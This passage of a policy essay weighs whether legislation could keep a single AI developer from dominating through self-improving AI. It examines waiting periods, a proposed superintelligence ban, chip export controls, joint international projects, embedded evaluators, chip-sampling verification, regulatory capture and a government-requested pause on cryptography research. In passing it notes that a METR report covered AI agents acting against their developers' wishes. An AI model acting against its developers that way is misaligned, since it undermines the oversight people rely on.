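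If only the leader had to wait, the follower could gain up to two or three months each time. The gain would usually be smaller, because the leader could continue its research with its previous model. If research with that model went 60% as fast as with the new one, a 75-day wait would set the leader back 30 days, and a 75-day lead would last about two and a half waits.

Requiring a wait before each new model would slow progress less than the proposal's supporters might hope. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months in total. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumed that the wait would begin in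 January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm one another.

Developers could weaken the rule further by making many small improvements, so that no model was "significantly" more capable than the last. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the last model that had completed its waiting period.

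Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use that model to make future models more capable, although it can use it for safety and security research (Parekh, 2026, in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). The wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. If AI were six model generations away from a dangerous level, the waits would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

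If the wording of Anthropic's experiment became law, developers would have to wait before using a model only if it "advances the frontier of capabilities". A follower could use its model immediately if it only matched the leader's existing model, but would have to wait if it overtook the leader. This would tend to keep developers close together, so the law would protect against one dominant company better than a rule that treats all developers alike. But it would also reward companies for staying just behind and give the leader a strong reason to hide its progress.

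An American law could not make Chinese developers wait. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait would set American developers back about four months, while Epoch AI estimates that they lead Chinese developers by seven months on average. The United States could probably impose this wait and stay ahead, but not a delay of several years.

Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will probably take many years, and therefore wants an immediate pause followed by an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build superintelligent AI first. They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take, and so about whether the American lead is long enough to finish it.

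Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that a developer may use for AI research. This would limit both the experiments the developer could run and the number of AI systems it could use as researchers. A uniform cap would also stop the leader from using extra money to speed up its research. However, a company that used its remaining chips to serve customers could still become very rich, so the cap would do little to weaken the premises about markets and factories.

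### The employees' letter and the proposed bans

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter doesn't specify a trigger, duty or penalty, or ask anyone to slow down yet. *Pacing the Frontier* argues that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone together. Those tools would also be useful for Amodei's waiting period, which officials can't enforce without knowing which model a company is using for its research.

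Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it had not become law by December. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). For violations, individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

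*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would directly prevent the first premise from holding, whether or not the AI was obedient. Its summary defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The second definition is close to the scenario's political endpoint, but it concerns the AI's abilities rather than its owner's power.

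The first definition is so broad that some existing models might meet it. A regulator would then have to decide which products to exempt, which would itself give the regulator a lot of power. The bill puts the department in the cabinet, where a president would probably have a lot of influence over approvals. An effective ban would stop any company from winning the race, but a president could still choose a winner by enforcing the ban selectively.

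Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won control in November, but President Trump has resisted greater oversight and could veto the bill. That month, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

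The narrower ban would have to distinguish recursive self-improvement from ordinary software development. Amodei notes that companies have used AI for years to make chip calculations more efficient and to write code that filters training data. A ban on all such uses would outlaw much of what AI companies now do. A ban only on research without human involvement would be easy to evade, because a company could keep one employee to approve whatever the AI proposed. A limit on how much computing power AI systems may use for research without detailed human review would be harder to evade, but inspectors would have to judge whether the review was genuine.

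### Chip controls

Most of these laws and proposals apply to the leader or to every developer in one country. Export controls on chips are now the main legal limit on followers. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, and deliberate violations can lead to 20 years in prison. Chinese developers could still rent such chips in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

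The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If each new Moonshot model is seven months behind the frontier when it comes out, the company is ten months behind on average with a release every six months, and 13 months behind with a release every twelve. Its new models would probably also be further behind at release, because the company would have less computing power to train them.

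Chip controls therefore make the second premise more plausible for the United States as a whole. They don't help OpenAI stay ahead of Google, since both can buy the same chips. But if American competitors merged or fell behind, a strong Chinese developer might be the only company left to prevent a monopoly, and the controls would then help the leader keep its monopoly by holding that developer back.

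Supporters of export controls can reply that a longer American lead leaves developers more time for safety measures. If the controls added three months to the lead over China, they would offset most of the four-month delay caused by a 60-day wait. Amodei wants both tighter export controls and a slower pace at home. This combination makes sense if developers spend the extra months on safety, but without a binding wait, they could use them to get further ahead.

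### Joint or public control

Another approach is to let a single international project build the most advanced AI, with several governments sharing control of it. If nobody can catch up with the first developer, this could keep the lead from belonging to one company or country. Members could pause to test a dangerous model without fear that another member would overtake them, and a treaty could divide the profits.

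Forethought has suggested Intelsat as a model for governing advanced AI. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, and members voted in proportion to the shares they owned. The United States had a large technological lead and started with 61%, but it accepted an agreement, in effect from 1973, that limited each member to 40% of the votes. But satellites gave their owners far less power than self-improving AI would, so the United States had less to lose by sharing them.

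The main objection to a joint project is that it creates the monopoly it is meant to control. If one member, or the project's own director, seized the AI, nobody else would have a comparable system. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson similarly leaned against merging Western AI developers because they thought it would make extreme concentration of power more likely. A project run by one national government would carry the same risk as nationalising a developer.

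Technical safeguards could reduce this risk. The members could encrypt the weights and divide the key so that the model runs only if several of them agree, or spread the chips across countries so that no government could seize them all. These measures would also let members block one another, and they would not stop a thief who obtained an unencrypted copy from running it. Countries could instead agree only on limits and inspections, which would require them to share less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one such agreement in 2025, which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold. That would stop the leading developer without creating a joint project, but it would also require China and the United States to inspect each other's data centres.

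If California provides the money, SB 53 will create a group to plan CalCompute, a public cloud that would give researchers cheaper access to chips. CalCompute might help universities study advanced AI, but it would need a budget of many billions of dollars a year to compete with the leading developers.

Joint control is hard to negotiate once one party is clearly ahead. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international agency control all potentially dangerous nuclear activity. It offered to give up its monopoly on the bomb only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy its bombs first, and the talks failed. The leading AI developers are closer in capability than the two countries were in 1946, so none of them would have to give up a comparable monopoly. That could change within months if one of them built an AI that could improve itself.

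## Arguments that legislation would fail, and the replies

The premise that law cannot prevent dominance could mean that no law would work, or only that a law would fail if passed after the developer had pulled ahead. The second claim is much easier to defend, and it gives legislators a reason to hurry. Sceptics usually rely on one of five arguments, which concern speed, secrecy, jurisdiction, the developer's influence over the rules, and the state's willingness to enforce them.

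### Whether a law can arrive in time

Technology tends to change faster than law, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. The original draft, which came out 19 months before ChatGPT, had no rules for such models. California's SB 53 took only about a year from introduction to taking effect, but that is still twice as long as the lead Harris had in mind. In Congress, AI legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

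Waiting for better information can make regulation harder. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma for regulators. While a technology is new, they can change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. With self-improving AI, the shift from the first situation to the second might take only a few months.

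Legislatures can act quickly in an obvious emergency. In March 1933, with banks closed across the United States, Congress passed an emergency banking law in a single day, although most members had not seen a printed copy. But everyone could see that the banks had closed, whereas people outside a company might not notice a software intelligence explosion inside it.

A better reply is that a legislature can grant powers in advance and specify what triggers them. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, each time without a new law or a court order. Regulators can also use powers granted in advance to take over a whole company. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank and took control of it the next day, under laws that were decades old.

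The same bank shows how a trigger can fail by measuring the wrong thing. A 1991 law requires regulators to intervene when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank's official capital stayed well above those levels until the end because the official figure left out most of the bank's bond losses.

For AI, the trigger could be the share of research that AI does without people, the pace of progress on a benchmark index, or the computing power a developer uses for internal research. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress has already provided a rough trial. METR's best estimate from the company's benchmark index was just under a doubling, but the true figure could easily have been above or below that threshold. With evidence this uncertain, the burden of proof matters as much as the number in the law. A law with the same threshold would have applied if the developer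 had to prove that progress had not doubled, but not if officials had to prove that it had.

It also matters who decides that the threshold has been met. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold almost four months after METR thought its models had plausibly crossed it. At twice the old pace, a law triggered by the announcement could have missed progress that used to take nearly eight months.

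Legislators could reduce this problem with two triggers. An early one, which might often be a false alarm, would only bring evaluators into the company. A later one would require a waiting period or a limit on computing power. The developer could still challenge the decision in court, so the law would also have to require compliance until the court ruled.

The argument from speed is very strong against a statute that legislators start drafting after one developer has taken the lead, but it has little force against powers that officials already hold. Congress has not yet granted any powers designed to constrain such a developer.

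### Whether anyone outside would know

A legal trigger is useless if officials can't tell when a developer has reached it. The usual reply is that the law could place evaluators inside the company and require regular reports. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the best test so far of what such evaluators could find out.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models (Bot Mutiny). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment. In return, METR could disclose when Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

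The evaluators did learn how close Anthropic thought AI was to doubling the speed of its research, which readers of the public report could not know. The public report, released in August, stated only that AI was not yet speeding up the company's research by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

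METR could see the evidence that the redactions hid from the public and competitors. A law could similarly give officials the full evidence and forbid them to publish it, as already happens with bank examiners and tax inspectors, so the redactions are weaker evidence against regulation than they first appear. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no important redactions except where it noted them. That report covered AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, while the assessment of research speed came closer to trade secrets that could help other developers. Someone worried mainly about monopoly might want trailing developers to get this help, but it would also speed up the race.

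METR's access had more serious limits. Anthropic granted it voluntarily, and a company with something to hide could refuse. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, even to Anthropic's own researchers. After an earlier review of the company in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

Having more examiners on site doesn't always help. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office, while about 65 federal examiners were working at the bank. They learned how serious the problem was largely from the press, and a Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trading unit's figures out of some regular reports.

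Evaluators who visit for a few months would also be too slow. METR's staff arrived on 12 August, and METR published the assessment 85 days later, on 5 November. If AI compressed three years of progress into one, the company would make more than eight months' worth of progress in those 85 days. The law would need permanent evaluators who could alert officials the same day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and moves them every few years so that they don't become too close to the staff.

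Evaluators can notice that something has changed without understanding every experiment, by counting the chips assigned to internal research, checking how many people still review the results, and asking employees. If AI replaced most researchers, evaluators would have far fewer people to ask and would need AI of their own to read the records. Secrecy is therefore a strong objection to the current laws, which rely mostly on the developer's own summaries, but a weaker one to a law that puts evaluators inside the company while people still do some of the research.

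### Whether the developer or the technology could go elsewhere

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI rules, but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI could have left more easily than most manufacturers could, because it would have lost customers but not its main data centres.

A developer would find it much harder to escape a law by leaving the United States than by leaving a small country. The weights of a large model fit on a few hard drives, but running thousands of copies takes chips, buildings and electricity, which nobody can move in a few weeks. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. American export rules also cover many advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so a developer that moved to the Gulf could still need Washington's permission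 to buy more chips. If Belgium passed a strict law by itself, however, a company could keep its research elsewhere.

A better argument is that a rival country might go first. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, Anthropic had lost nearly two months to a pause in one kind of research by early December. A source said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap at seven months, which leaves somewhat more time for such delays.

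Countries could agree to slow down together if each could check what the others were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they were training, and developers would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips to confirm that each fingerprint matched a declared run.

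The sample could be fairly small. If a country secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, and each inspection of such a chip revealed it, the chance of missing the run would be:

chance of missing it = 0.99^(number of chips inspected)

If a secret run used 1% of the chips, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 5% chance of missing it. If the run used only 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same result. They would also need to know where all the chips were, since they can't sample from a warehouse they don't know about.

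Other methods could help to find such a warehouse. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists ten, including satellite images, customs records, energy monitoring and whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found that countries could eventually combine six largely independent layers of checks. Many of the technologies the RAND report describes still have to be built or tested against someone trying to cheat, so a treaty signed now would have to start with inspectors and paperwork.

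A treaty on AI might achieve little without inspections. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system for checking compliance, and then built a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in about three years. Algorithms would be harder to inspect, though, because they can't be counted as easily as missiles.

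Progress in software would also make cheating easier. A training run on 100,000 advanced chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide. If software became a thousand times as efficient, 100 chips could do the same work, using about as much electricity as a hundred American homes. Inspectors would probably never find them. A verified agreement that could work before a software intelligence explosion could therefore become almost impossible to enforce afterward.

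China would also have to agree. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and mentions White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors into data centres. Until there is an agreement, competition from China is a good reason not to impose a delay longer than the American lead, but evaluators and reporting take developers very little time, so it isn't a good reason to reject them.

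### Whether the leader would write the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The economist George Stigler developed the idea in 1971, when he argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A company gains from a strict rule if the rule hurts its competitors more.

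American airlines are a standard example of regulation protecting existing companies from competition. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to offer scheduled flights, and approved none. The existing airlines had to accept controls on their fares, but they were safe from newcomers until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

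Sacks had made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Amodei replied that the company had supported SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. This is a good answer for very small companies but a less convincing one for those just above the revenue limit. If complying with a law cost $20 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of its revenue on compliance. Anthropic would spend about 0.03%, at its third-quarter rate of revenue.

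However, a newcomer to frontier AI already needs billions of dollars for chips, so another $20 million would rarely keep it out. A licensing requirement could, because an official could refuse the licence. Amodei's plan would let the government block dangerous models, which is closer to licensing than to a reporting duty, so Sacks's charge applies more strongly to that power than to the rest of the plan.

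Some of Anthropic's main competitors like the idea too. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. They would be unlikely to support rules that mainly helped Anthropic, but they might well support rules that protected all the large developers from everyone else. Such rules would harm competition in general but would do less to help a single company become dominant, because the other large developers are the ones most able to stop it. The risk of one company becoming dominant would grow if those rivals fell behind and the rules kept anyone else from replacing them.

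Karpf also distrusts Amodei's motives, partly because Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf objects to AI companies setting the terms of their own supervision, and he thinks that letting a handful of companies race without constraints is likely to produce the worst outcomes. So people who share Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic can still want more regulation, provided that AI companies don't write it.

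If Anthropic is trying to capture the regulators, it has had little success. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside the company. In any case, legislators can judge a rule by its effects without settling anyone's motives. A waiting period that applied only to the leading developer would weaken that developer, while a permanent licence that only existing developers could realistically get would make a monopoly more likely.

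The risk of capture is therefore mostly an argument for choosing rules carefully. The risk also grows with time, because a dominant developer would have more money to spend on lobbying and would employ more of the people who understood the technology. Legislators could divide powers among several agencies and make the strongest powers expire unless renewed, so that the rules would not outlast their purpose by decades.

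### Whether the state would enforce the law

The last argument is that a government might be unable or unwilling to restrain a company it depended on. A dispute over cryptography in late 2026 provides some evidence about this.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work. On 3 December the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google had also done so. One said that Anthropic paused in October, and both said that Google's work had almost stopped in November.

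Two days after the Times report, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses they found, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they did not mention a pause. VandeHei thought it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. The anonymous accounts are therefore the main evidence that research stopped, although the statement confirms that the companies consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

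If those accounts are right, the government got three of the world's leading AI developers to stop valuable research within months, without a new law or a court order. A state can evidently restrain private developers when it sees a threat to its security.

But the companies cooperated, and the government knew about the discoveries because the companies had reported them. They also don't make their money from code-breaking. Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it is so strong. An order to stop automating AI research would threaten each company's whole business. None of the three was dominant at the time, and a company that expected to become dominant would have much more reason to resist.

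The legal basis for the NSA's plans is also unclear. The agency was considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic work, and a first look at any significant findings. Geo News reports that Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and predicted that the plans would fail because foreign companies would do the same research.

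Soghoian's argument has a precedent in the 1990s, when the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption software. Supporters of the program PGP printed its source code in a book, which they could legally send abroad, and people there scanned it back into a computer. The government eventually dropped most of the controls. Rules about algorithms would have the same weakness, but rules about chips would not, because 100,000 chips can't be sent abroad as text.

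VandeHei makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", but does not name the models or explain the decisions. If accurate, the claim would be stronger evidence of state power, because new models are the companies' main products and blocking one would cost them far more than pausing cryptography research.

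In public, the same administration had taken a very different position. Basu summed up the terms of its September accord with AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to make the accord binding. Officials who dislike regulation may therefore still intervene when they think national security is at stake, but it is much less certain that they would do so because a friendly company was getting too rich.

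A state willing to act could still arrest executives, freeze bank accounts and disconnect data centres, even if the company had better AI. It could also use a competitor's AI to understand what the company was doing. If progress were three times as fast as it has been recently, a competitor's model that was a few months behind would probably be good enough, since the state would also control the police and the power supply. If progress were ten times as fast, that model would be so far behind that officials might no longer understand what the company was doing.

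Governments would also have to act before hospitals, banks and the armed forces relied on the company's systems. Besides buying from several suppliers, a government could require the leading company to deposit a copy of its weights, so that someone else could run the systems if the company refused to. That copy would need strong protection, since a thief or a president could misuse it.

Legislators can't make a president want to enforce a law, but they can avoid relying on the president alone. They could let state attorneys general and rival developers sue, and require evaluators to report to Congress as well as to the executive. Secret controls like the ones VandeHei describes instead restrain the company by giving more power to a few officials, who could also use it to help a developer they favour.

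### How early a law would have to be

The arguments from speed and secrecy support only the claim that late laws would fail, because legislators could plan for both in advance. The same is mostly true of the arguments from the leading developer's influence and its ability to relocate. An early law would help much less if a rival country refused inspections, or if a head of government wanted the first developer to win. These cases come closest to showing that law cannot work at all, and both depend on what governments choose to do.

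There may be little time left to legislate. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, about 14 months before March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. A bill introduced that January would take effect about two months before OpenAI's target date if it moved as fast as SB 53, but not until 2031 if it moved at the speed of the EU's AI Act. President Trump could also veto it.

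Evaluators could be in place much sooner than treaty inspectors or special chips. Amodei called for them in September 2026, and Anthropic had begun working with some by November. Congress could start by requiring every leading developer to give evaluators access, then use their findings to set the triggers for stronger powers. Waiting for proof that one company had pulled far ahead would be riskier. In Sytsma's simulations, even strong measures usually failed to hold back a self-improving leader whose income had already reached five times its rival's.
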